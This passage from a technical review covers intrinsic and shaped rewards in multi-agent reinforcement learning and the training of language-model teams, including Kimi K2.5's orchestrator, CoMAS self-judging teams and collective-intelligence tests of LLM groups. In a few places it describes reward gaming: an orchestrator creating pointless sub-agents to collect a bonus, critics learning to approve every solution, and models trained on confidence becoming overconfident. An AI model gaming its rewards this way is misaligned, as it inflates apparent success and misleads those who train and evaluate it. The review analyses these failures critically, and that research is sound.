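The first task was harder for bigger teams. With four treasures and four agents, teams collected an average of 1.90 treasures using burrowing, 2.04 using the selector, and none using covering. Each average comes from only six runs, and in some cases the runs varied widely. For example, leader-follower averaged 2.66 when four agents had to collect the same treasure, with a standard deviation of 2.06.

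A weakness of the minimum reward is that if one agent is the first to reach every treasure, the bonus for going there shrinks for the others too, and they never learn that the treasures exist.

The selector matched or beat the best fixed reward in most settings. Its clearest gains came when each agent had its own treasure, a task that seems to require no coordination. Iqbal and Sha examined two of these runs and found that the selector switched to burrowing at about the time the agents solved the task. Burrowing alone often failed because an agent could commit to the wrong region and never leave it. The selector could switch to burrowing once the agents' regions happened to contain the right treasures.

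However, the selector did worse than leader-follower when agents had to meet at one treasure in VizDoom, and with three agents on the grid (1.80 against 3.00). Iqbal and Sha suggest that these tasks favor committing early to one way of exploring, which the selector can't do because it keeps trying all five.

A revised version of the paper adds a task that alternates between collecting everything and meeting at one treasure. Agents using the selector found 4.03 treasures on average, compared with 3.04 for those using the best fixed reward, though the two spreads overlap. Iqbal and Sha also tested three methods without a novelty reward on the first task, and all three failed to learn. In these tests, agents with a poorly chosen novelty reward therefore did little worse than agents with none, but much worse than agents with the right one.

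### Rewarding an agent's own contribution to the search

Aydeniz and colleagues apply the comparison behind the difference reward to exploration. Where the difference reward removes an agent's action from the score, their counterfactual conditional likelihood (CCL) reward asks how the team's joint observation would have looked if one agent had stayed where it was. The calculation has four steps:

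1. A fixed random network compresses each agent's observation into four numbers. The numbers for all the agents, side by side, describe the team's situation.
2. For each agent, the method builds a second version of that situation, in which this agent still has its previous observation.
3. It measures how far each version is from similar situations earlier in the episode, and uses the larger distance as a radius.
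4. It counts how many of the agent's own past observations lie within that radius of its new observation, and how many lie within it of its previous one.

With these two counts, n_new and n_old, the raw reward is:

r = ψ(n_new + 1) − ψ(n_old + 1)

The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. Aydeniz and colleagues explain that an agent should receive a larger reward when its actual observation fits the team's behaviour better than the alternative does. But their algorithm reverses the sign of r and passes it through a function that makes every result positive. If an agent moves from a place with eight similar past observations to one with two, the raw reward r is −1.22 and the agent receives 1.48. It receives 0.26 for the opposite move and 0.69 for staying still. In practice, the algorithm favours the less familiar place, much as an ordinary novelty reward does, and the teammates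 affect the result only through the radius.

The CCL reward nevertheless worked well in simulation. Aydeniz and colleagues compared it with an ordinary novelty reward, given for observations far from the agent's own earlier ones, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the hardest rover task, a single site required the whole team of three to six rovers. Agents with the ordinary reward failed to observe the site, and their paths clustered in the same areas. Agents with the CCL reward learned to reach it together. They also did better in three smaller games where three agents faced an opponent.

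In the rover tests, Aydeniz and colleagues multiplied the internal reward by a site's value when a rover came within range, which gave the agents a hint about where to go. They gave no such hint in the smaller games. They didn't compare CCL with the rewards of Iqbal and Sha, so it is unclear whether the counterfactual step is better than sharing visit counts. They expect the distance estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

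Mixing the two rewards often sped up early learning. The best weight for the ordinary novelty reward was 0.5 in tasks where that reward worked moderately well alone, and 0.1 in tasks where it failed.

### Rewards for joint effects and for influence on a teammate's state

Novelty rewards send agents to new places, but a team may also need to discover new things to do together. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward for joint actions whose effect differs from the combined predictions for each agent acting alone. If two robot arms push separate blocks, each block moves as predicted, so the reward is small. If they lift a tray that neither could lift alone, the separate predictions are wrong and the reward is large. In tests with two-armed robots and with groups learning to move, this reward led to faster learning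 than the external reward alone or an ordinary reward for surprise.

Another signal measures how an agent's action changes a teammate's next state. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds this measure, weighted by α, to the team's external reward. An agent can earn this reward by pushing a teammate or unlocking a door in front of it, even if the teammate's choices stay the same. The influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest instead measured changes in what a neighbour would choose to do.

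### Learning individual rewards from the team's return

All these rewards rest on somebody's guess about what useful exploration looks like. LIIR, a 2019 method whose name stands for "learning individual intrinsic reward", instead gives each agent a reward function with adjustable parameters and changes them to raise the team's external return. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DCIR*, use the same procedure and set out its central equation:

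∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′

J is the team's expected external return, η is the parameters of an agent's internal reward, and θ′ is the agent's policy after it has learned from that reward. The first factor measures how a small change in the policy would affect the team's return, and the second measures how a small change in the internal reward would change the policy.

Suppose that raising an agent's reward for holding a door open by one unit would raise the policy parameter for holding it by 0.1, and that each unit of that parameter adds 4 to the team's return. Raising the reward by one unit would then add 0.4 to the team's return, so the method increases the reward. This calculation gives a direction for improvement after each policy update, although it accounts for the effect of only one update. Population-based training in Capture the Flag had to try a changed reward and wait for the results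 of many matches.

Lin and colleagues used the procedure to learn when teammates should act alike. They compared two agents' action probabilities given the same observation, and a second network set how much to reward or penalise the difference. In a pilot test of existing methods, 75% of agents behaved alike when the task required it, and 69% behaved differently when they needed to. With the learned reward, the figures were 88% and 97%.

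The gradient is useful only after the team has earned some external reward. In the rover task, if a team has always scored zero, its scores provide no evidence that any internal reward is better than another.

### Three rewards at once in Hanabi

Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a novelty reward could solve this problem by helping agents reach the external reward early in training. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Each agent learned from a weighted sum of the game's score, a learned internal reward and novelty measured by random network distillation.

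They tuned the weights with three random seeds, which set the random numbers for a training run, and then evaluated the best combination with ten more. Its weights were 0.495 for the score, 0.01 for the learned reward and 0.495 for novelty. It had the highest average result, and its advantage was statistically significant over the score alone (p = 0.013) and the score with the learned reward (p = 0.011), but not over the score with novelty (p = 0.061).

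The evidence that the learned reward helped is therefore weak. Without novelty, the learned reward did about as well as the score alone. Its best weight, 0.01, was the smallest that Jayakody and colleagues tried, and they suggest that larger weights can harm performance. Novelty could safely have a much larger weight because random network distillation gives almost no reward once the agents are familiar with the game.

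### Adding a reward without changing what is optimal

Any added reward may change which policy is best. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) names this as a risk of hand-made rewards and cites a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. That paper is the source of potential-based shaping, which produces shaping rewards in the strict sense described earlier:

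F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, a number the designer gives to every state according to how promising it looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives F on top of its external reward. As before, γ is the discount factor.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the potential be 10 beside a door and 0 everywhere else. An agent that steps up to the door receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If it then steps away, it receives 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 after one step of discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. If it waits at the door, it receives −1 per step, which also adds up to −9 after discounting over an unlimited time. A plain bonus of 9 for reaching the door would teach the agent to walk back and forth.

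The same cancellation happens along every path. Each potential enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the potential of the starting state, so the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). Because the agent can't change where it started, every policy's total shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. If an episode can end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, or an agent that finishes beside the door will keep the 9.

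The guarantee is weaker for several learners. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the argument above applies to the remaining agent. All its options shift equally, so its best response stays the same. The added reward therefore doesn't change the Nash equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach. The two robots in the bar section could settle on carrying small parcels, for a total of 2, or on lifting the large one together, for a total of 5. A high potential near the large parcel may bring both robots there at the same time and lead to the better equilibrium, while a high potential near the small parcels may keep them in the worse one.

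None of the novelty rewards above comes with this guarantee. A visit-count bonus rewards an agent for reaching a state and subtracts nothing when it leaves. The CCL reward is positive at every step, so it can't cancel out either. In a task that ends on success, it could encourage agents to delay finishing. The rewards for joint effects and influence also lack the guarantee. So do rewards learned by gradient, although the outer loop tends to correct a learned reward that lowers the team's return.

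Potential-based shaping requires the designer to know which states are promising. When nobody knows where the external reward is, a novelty reward may be the only practical choice.

### Choosing β and letting the bonus fade

A designer without the guarantee can still limit the harm by letting the bonus fade. With β = 0.1, the first visit to a cell in Iqbal and Sha's grid adds 0.1 to an agent's reward, and the hundredth adds about 0.004. Once the bonus is negligible everywhere the agents go, the external reward alone determines which policies are best. But by then the agents may have settled into an equilibrium that none of them can improve on alone, with too little bonus left to make them try anything else.

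The speed of fading therefore matters as much as the initial weight. If the bonus disappears before the team has found the external reward, the agents again have only that rare reward to learn from. If it lasts too long, they keep exploring when they should be using what they have found. The minimum reward can fade too early for one agent and at the right time for another, as happened when a single agent reached all the treasures first. A value of β from one task is also a poor guide to another, since its effect depends on the size of the external reward and how quickly novelty runs out.

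*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* is more critical of weighted sums, citing earlier work in which they failed to solve or generalise to complex coordination tasks. The treasure hunts show that weighted sums can work, but each task also needed the right novelty reward.

Another option is to withhold the bonus from the agents that have to do the task. Andres and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which a central agent explored with novelty rewards, while the other agents learned from its stored experience. Their exploration improved even though they received no bonus. When the researchers gave them the novelty reward directly, their results got worse.

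## Teams of language models trained with rewards for working together

Language models can already read, search and write, so a team of them can usually solve some tasks before team training begins, which gives it successes to learn from. The harder problem is working out which messages contributed to those successes. Reinforcement learning treats each model as a policy whose actions are tokens, the words or parts of words it writes one at a time. The trainer scores the final answer and then adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that led to it.

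A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. The credit for attempt j is:

A_j = r_j − r̄

Here r_j is the reward for that attempt and r̄ is the average reward across all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Every token in an attempt receives the same credit.

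Suppose three models exchange twelve messages before one of them gives the right answer. All twelve messages get +0.75, including the fourth, which makes a false claim that another model corrects in the fifth. Subtracting the average compares whole attempts, so it can't distinguish one team member's contribution from another's. False claims should appear more often in failed attempts, so training should gradually discourage them, but this may take a great many attempts.

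*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI, trains one coordinating model mainly on a task score and keeps its helpers fixed. In contrast, *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains every member of the team on judgements made by the members themselves, without an answer key.

### Kimi K2.5: one learner and up to 100 fixed helpers

K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into subtasks, creates sub-agents to work on them at the same time, and combines their results. It decides how many sub-agents to create and what each should specialise in. The announcement by Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

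Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports as observations, like the results of a web search. Moonshot chose this design to avoid the credit-assignment problem and the instability of several agents learning at once. The drawback is that the sub-agents can't learn to be better partners, for example by reporting their doubts.

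The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, is the external reward and rates the answer. The other two are internal rewards. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. Suppose an orchestrator at first solves 50% of problems alone but only 30% with sub-agents, because it divides the work badly. If it learns only from the task score, it will stop delegating before it has practised enough to do it well. A bonus of 0.3 for creating sub-agents raises the average reward for delegating from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so it keeps practising.

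The orchestrator can also earn the bonus by starting sub-agents that have nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added r_finish to discourage it. This probably doesn't prevent the problem entirely, since an orchestrator could hand out subtasks that are trivial to finish.

Both weights fall to zero during training, so these bonuses fade out, as novelty rewards often do. In the example, an orchestrator that has learned to solve 70% of problems with sub-agents will keep delegating without the bonus. One that solves only 40% with them has an incentive to go back to working alone.

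### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also limited how long the orchestrator could take, using a measure called critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

At each stage, the measure counts as critical the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 53 steps, but only 31 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps reduces the critical steps to 16. If the original three sub-agents were instead joined by ten more that took five steps each, the critical steps would stay at 31, so the measure would neither reward the additions nor penalise the 50 wasted steps.

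The training tasks also favoured delegation, because they included long documents, large batches of downloads and searches across many independent sources, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. The prompts contained no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel. Accuracy and the number of sub-agents working at once both rose during training, but this doesn't show how much r_parallel contributed, because the tasks and the step limit also encouraged delegation.

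### Accuracy and time

Moonshot compared the team with K2.5 working alone on three benchmarks. BrowseComp requires research across many web pages, and WideSearch requires collecting many separate pieces of information. The third benchmark is Moonshot's own set of large tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
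| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp overstates the value of teamwork. A single agent can run out of room for the text it has read. When K2.5 worked alone but discarded old material to make space, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the team. Each sub-agent has its own space for text and sends back only what the orchestrator needs, so part of the 17.8-point gain probably came from having more room to read. Moonshot also describes the system as a way of managing context. The largest remaining gain is on Moonshot's own benchmark, which it designed to reward splitting up work.

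The time savings are easier to attribute to parallel work. On WideSearch, the team reached the same score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. These figures measure how long a user waits, and a team that finishes sooner may still use more total computation.

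*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, measures the number of sub-agents running at once separately from the time they save. K2.5 had the highest average number, but its time saving was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Some sub-agents may have been waiting or repeating each other's work. Whether the bonus for creating sub-agents led K2.5 to run so many is unclear, because Qwen3.5-397B also ran many more in parallel than most models, and the benchmark didn't test how any of the models learned to do so.

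Moonshot's main results compare the team with a single agent, not with an orchestrator trained on the task score alone, so they don't show that either internal reward was necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, found that K2.5 was the only industrial system in its collection whose developer explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. It also found the published details insufficient to reproduce the training. Moonshot raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in K2.6.

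### Credit for one model's messages

If several members of a team learn at once, the trainer can't avoid the credit problem by keeping all but one fixed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses free-riding, where a model contributes nothing but still receives the team's reward. Its method, CCPO, applies the idea of the difference reward to language models. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), when two models work in sequence, CCPO prompts the second model again without the first model's message.

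If the second model is right 75% of the time with the first model's message and 70% without it, the message adds 0.05 to the expected score. The first model should therefore get only a small share of the credit.

Generating long answers again with each team member left out takes a lot of computation, so CCPO uses comparisons that need less. These comparisons account for each model's role and position in the team, and CCPO can often calculate them from text the team has already produced.

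Removing one member at a time also gives no credit to either of two models that both know the answer, the same problem that affected two drones following the same intruder. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), uses Shapley values, which average what a member adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. Each of the two models would then receive half of the credit. An exact calculation needs a score for every possible subset of the team, or 16 scores for four models and 1,024 for ten.

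Language-model teams have one advantage over the StarCraft teams described earlier. If the written record contains everything that matters about a team's situation, the trainer can return to any message, change it and let the team continue from there. *The Trace Is the State* proposes running these alternatives instead of estimating their outcomes. This is harder with a team that has sent emails or changed a database, because restoring the text doesn't undo those actions.

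According to the same paper, removing an agent, as CCPO does, introduces a shift into the comparison. This could happen if the second model does badly without a first message only because it has never worked without one, which would make the first model look more useful than it is.

### CoMAS: solve, criticise and score

All of these methods divide up a reward that somebody has to supply. Xue and colleagues tried to do without one. They trained teams of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on 2,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science. Each model had its own weights, and the training procedure picked a model at random for every step:

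1. Solve: a model reads the question and the recent discussion, and proposes a solution.
2. Criticise: a model looks for every possible mistake in that solution.
3. Score: a model reads the solution and the criticism, and gives the solution a score from 1 to 3.

A score of 3 means the solution is right and the criticism is invalid, 2 means the solution has minor flaws, and 1 means it has a fatal mistake. The team then starts another round. Teams of four went through eight rounds per question and could see only the last two rounds of discussion. Because the picks are random, a model sometimes criticises or scores its own solution.

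The score τ determines two rewards:

r(solution) = (τ − 1) / 2

r(criticism) = 1 − r(solution)

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, a score of 1 does the opposite, and a score of 2 gives each of them 0.5. The scorer gets 0 for a readable score and −1 for an unreadable one, whether or not the score is correct. Because the same model fills all three roles, its judgement as scorer can improve only indirectly, through what it learns from solving and criticising.

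One published discussion shows that an agent can be rewarded despite poor reasoning. The solver had to find the length of a copper wire from its weight and thickness. It used a thickness ten times too large and got 49.14 cm, when the answer is about 50 metres. The critic found this mistake but also listed false ones, and repeated 49.14 cm as the correct result. The scorer was right to reject the solution but gave the wrong reason, a supposedly incorrect value of π. It scored the solution 1, and the solver received a reward of 0 and the critic a reward of 1.

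### Removing the critic or the scorer

Xue and colleagues tested two simpler versions. In one, models scored solutions without reading any criticism. Rewards started at about 0.8, then fell as the models became stricter judges. In the other, there was no separate scorer, and the critics judged solutions directly. A solution's reward was the share of critics who supported it, and critics earned rewards for agreeing with each other. Rewards rose towards the maximum because the models learned to approve every solution. Unanimous approval rewards everyone in this version, whereas the solver and critic can't both win in the full version.

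The full version kept average rewards near 0.5, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stable training. But the solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 however good the solutions are.

On tests where a model worked alone, both simpler versions scored below the untrained model on average, by 0.7 points without criticism and 0.2 points without scoring. The full version scored 1.8 points above it. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the full design, because Xue and colleagues write that the simpler versions used two models, but the scores they list for the full version come from teams of four. With two models, the full version scored 0.6 points above the untrained model.

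### More models, or more training?

The trained models took seven tests in four settings: a single answer, a majority vote over several answers from one model, a team conversation run with the AutoGen framework, and a debate. The table gives averages over the seven tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Setting | Untrained | Trained alone | Trained in a team of 2 | Trained in a team of 4 |
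|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 54.2 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| AutoGen conversation | 33.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Debate | 56.5 | 56.4 | 57.7 | 58.3 |

The most striking gain was in AutoGen, where training raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 52.6% to 72.4%. But one untrained model answering alone scored 84.0%, and it beat the trained AutoGen teams on all seven tests, so training mostly recovered some of the accuracy lost by using the conversation format. Most of this recovery didn't depend on teammates. A model that trained by solving, criticising and scoring on its own gained 7.9 points on average, compared with 9.8 for a model from a team of four. A larger model that already performed well in AutoGen gained only 0.4 to 2.6 points there.

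In the other settings, a model that trained alone gained almost nothing, while models from teams of four gained 1.5 to 2.0 points. Teamwork may not explain the difference, because the teams also produced 16 times as many interactions and 16 times as much text as the single model, and discussed each question for more rounds. A fair test would give a single model as much practice as a team of four.

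Mixing different models may also help. When Xue and colleagues paired the Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size, the average gains were 2.1 to 2.8 points in three of the four settings, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for two Qwen models. In the fourth setting, AutoGen, the mixed pair gained less than the two Qwen models.

### Training on confidence

A team's judgement is only one possible substitute for an answer key. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three rewards based on how certain a single model is of its own words. One of them is:

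r(y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, the reward is −0.11. At 60%, it is −0.51. The formula doesn't contain the right answer, so the model earns more for a wrong answer it is confident in than for a right answer it is less sure of. Zhang and colleagues proved that all three rewards make a model's output less varied, although two of the proofs rely on simplified models of learning.

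They trained several small models on mathematics problems. Base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, generally improved for about 20 updates and then got worse. In some runs, training collapsed. On a test of 500 problems, one base model's correctly formatted right answers rose from 260 to 288 after 20 updates, but its right answers in any format hardly changed, from 291 to 289. The model had mainly learned to format its answers correctly. After 40 updates, the number of right answers had fallen to 261 according to the detailed breakdown, although the paper's text gives 235.

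Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, became rarer as training continued. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models first became less hesitant and later too quick to commit to a wrong answer. Models already trained to follow instructions started out more certain and gained little. Unlike the models that declined, one with extensive training in mathematics kept improving throughout.

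Zhang and colleagues left out rewards based on majority votes, but voting has a similar weakness. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to each question are always the same. If its most common answer earns the reward, training pushes its accuracy towards 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. Rewarding agreement among models can fail the same way when they share a misconception.

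Xue and colleagues included TTRL, a voting method, in their comparisons. It did well on mathematics when a model worked alone, but lowered the GSM8K score in AutoGen from 52.6% to 41.0%. This is weak evidence against voting, because TTRL received placeholder rewards on the coding and science questions, which made up 70% of the training set.

### Whether a group can replace the answer key

CoMAS improved an instruction-trained model, the kind that gained little from confidence rewards. Over five repeated tests with single answers, it raised the average score by 2.0 points. MAPoRL, a method for training debating models that used an external check of the answers in this experiment, raised it by 1.3. The repeats used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

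The rewards inside the group were not very accurate. Xue and colleagues compared them with an answer key that the models never saw. At the start, 39.5% of the solutions rewarded as correct were correct, while the models' accuracy on a validation set was 38.4%. After 30 updates, the figures were 50.1% and 45.8%. If validation accuracy approximates the share of correct solutions in the discussions, random rewards would have been almost as precise. The share of correct solutions that were rewarded as correct rose from 20% to 38% within ten updates, then fell to 29%.

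A model can learn something from a weak signal if it sees the signal hundreds of thousands of times and the signal's errors aren't all in the same direction. Criticism may provide such a signal because a model can sometimes spot a mistake that it would have made itself. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes, and CoMAS has no way to correct an error that the solver, critic and scorer all share.

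The experiment was also too short to rule out the later decline that Zhang and colleagues found, since the models went through the questions only once. In K2.5, the internal rewards are gradually phased out, and the orchestrator is then trained on its task score. CoMAS has no such score, so someone with an answer key still has to check whether the team is improving and decide when to stop training.

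## Testing 108 groups of language models for a general group ability

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator for particular kinds of work, and a team that is good at web research may be poor at mathematics. In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether groups of language models also have a general ability that carries over across tasks. They took their method from research on people.

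### One factor behind the results of human groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave five tasks to 40 groups of three people. The table shows the correlation between the groups' scores on each pair of tasks, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| | Brainstorming | Visual puzzles | Moral reasoning | Shopping plan |
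|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral reasoning | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
| Shopping plan | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All ten correlations are positive, with an average of 0.28, so groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. Factor analysis looks for a single score that could account for this pattern. It puts the tasks on a common scale, so that each contributes one unit of variance, and then finds the weighted sum of the task scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. If every pair of k tasks had the same correlation r, the share captured would be:

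share = (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

With five tasks and r = 0.28, this gives 42%, close to the 43% that Woolley and colleagues found. Five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, because the sum can always capture at least one task's variance, so the 43% should be compared with 20%, not zero. A stricter calculation, which counts only the variance the tasks share, gave 31%. In a second study of 152 groups, the two figures were 44% and 35%. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* later found a first factor of 49% in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that communicated by text online.

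The factor also predicted how well groups played checkers against a computer, a task outside the original five, with a correlation of 0.52. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated with the checkers results at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

### Members' ability, or something more?

In the combined data of Woolley and colleagues, members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with the group factor, so having clever members explains little of why some groups do well across tasks. Groups did better when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people score near the top of the eye test, which makes it a poor measure of differences between them.

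Other psychologists found a much larger role for individual ability. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) recounts studies by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from Riedl and colleagues, who in 2021 combined 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups. They found that one factor explained 44% of the variance on average, and that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' ability did. Rowe and colleagues object that this analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which reached different conclusions. Rowe and colleagues' own data fitted two factors better than one, but came from only 29 groups.

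Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that the group factor predicted performance on other tasks with an average correlation of 0.26. Only four of the studies they reviewed had taken members' intelligence into account. The human evidence therefore supports some general group ability but does not settle how much of it comes from the members.

### Eight models in 108 groups

Zhou and colleagues built groups of three, five or eight agents from eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The groups worked as follows:

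1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the latest answers of the agents it has a connection to, and revises its own.
3. After two or three rounds in total, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. For code and writing, it is the answer most similar to all the others.

Some groups had a full network, in which every agent could see every other agent's answers. Some had a star network, in which a central agent saw all the other agents' answers and they saw only the central agent's. The rest had random networks.

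The five tasks were answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects, solving school mathematics problems, finding a legal chess move, programming, and writing text that contained 20 to 30 given words. The writing score was the percentage of those words that appeared, so it did not measure style.

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Chess moves | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.85 | | | |
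| Chess moves | 0.51 | 0.34 | | |
| Programming | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.52 | |
| Writing | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The average correlation is 0.55, about twice that of the human groups. The first factor explains 66.3% of the variance, and the second explains 18.7%. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the first factor from four tasks and used it to predict the fifth, the correlation was above 0.8 for three of the tasks and about 0.5 for the other two.

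Much of the factor's strength comes from the knowledge, mathematics and programming tasks. The three correlations among these tasks are about 0.85, while the other seven average 0.42. Scores for chess moves and writing are almost unrelated.

It is also doubtful that a single factor is enough to describe these results. Zhou and colleagues report a comparative fit index of 0.967, which usually counts as good. But a chi-squared test gave 30.6 (p < 0.001), so the correlations differ from a one-factor pattern by more than chance would explain. The same test on the first human study gave 1.66 (p = 0.89). Large samples make small departures easier to detect, but the root mean square error of approximation, which allows for sample size, is about 0.22 for the language models and 0.01 for the human groups. Researchers usually want it below about 0.08.

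The 108 groups also cover only 54 distinct designs. Each design was run once with two rounds and once with three, and the two versions usually scored within a few points of each other. Every group of three consisted of copies of a single model, and every group of eight contained one of each model in a random network, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of membership and network. The clearest test of size compares three copies of a model with five. The larger group scored higher for seven of the eight models, and the average gain across all eight was about four points on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

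### Putting the ablest agent in the middle

Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict a group's general score from its design. Their best predictor was skill congruence, which they define as:

skill congruence = correlation between each agent's ability and its number of connections

They measured ability by testing each model alone. In one star-shaped group of five agents, the central agent had an ability score of 116.3 and the others had 95.2, 94.5, 92.1 and 80.5. The central agent had four connections and the others had one each, which gives a skill congruence of 0.89. With the weakest agent in the centre, the congruence would be −0.66.

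That star scored 108.4. Another group, with a random network, had the same members except that a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, replaced the one with an ability of 92.1. This group scored 98.8, although running it through the five tasks cost 5.49 yuan, compared with 3.13 for the star. The difference in scores is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues describe it as 9.7%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

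They also fitted a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, and measured how important each group feature was to its predictions. Skill congruence accounted for more than 50% of the total importance and members' average ability for 37%. They conclude that how agents work together matters more than their individual ability.

Skill congruence is a correlation, so it is undefined when either of its variables is constant. This happens in 38 of the 108 groups, which are full networks where every agent has the same number of connections. In 32 of these, all the agents are copies of one model, so ability doesn't vary either. Zhou and colleagues do not say what value they used for these groups. If they used zero, for example, the random forest could use it to identify full networks, and some of the measured importance would come from telling types of group apart.

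The published scores of individual groups suggest that the agents' ability matters more than how they are connected. With the same full network and two rounds, five copies of GLM-4-9B scored 65.6 and five copies of Qwen2.5-72B scored 120.1, a difference of 54.5 points. The effect of connections is clearest in the five stars built from the members of the 108.4 group, each with a different agent in the centre. With two rounds, their scores ranged from 86.7 to 108.4, a difference of about 22 points. A full network of the same five agents scored 97.5.

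Connections clearly made a difference, but the star may have worked by letting one agent decide. After the first round, the outer agents see only the central agent's answer, and if most of them adopt it, it wins the vote. A star with the strongest model in the centre may therefore do little more than return that model's answer. No mixed group scored as high as five copies of Qwen2.5-72B, which reached 120.8 with three rounds.

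### Would the factor survive a control for ability?

Zhou and colleagues did not check whether a general factor remained after removing the effect of members' ability, so their results can't show that the factor is a property of the group. Suppose working together adds nothing, and every group's score on each task is just the average of its members' scores. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming, groups of them will be good at both, and factor analysis will still produce a "group" factor.

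Single models do show such a pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure for the groups was 66.3%, though on different tasks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) also found a general factor, stronger than the one usually found in people, but warned that similarity among the tests may have inflated it. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests researchers include.

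The tasks make a distinct group ability even harder to detect, because a model can do all five alone and none requires agents to combine separate pieces of information or divide up work. *Superminds Test* tries to test different levels of group ability separately, in a large society of agents.

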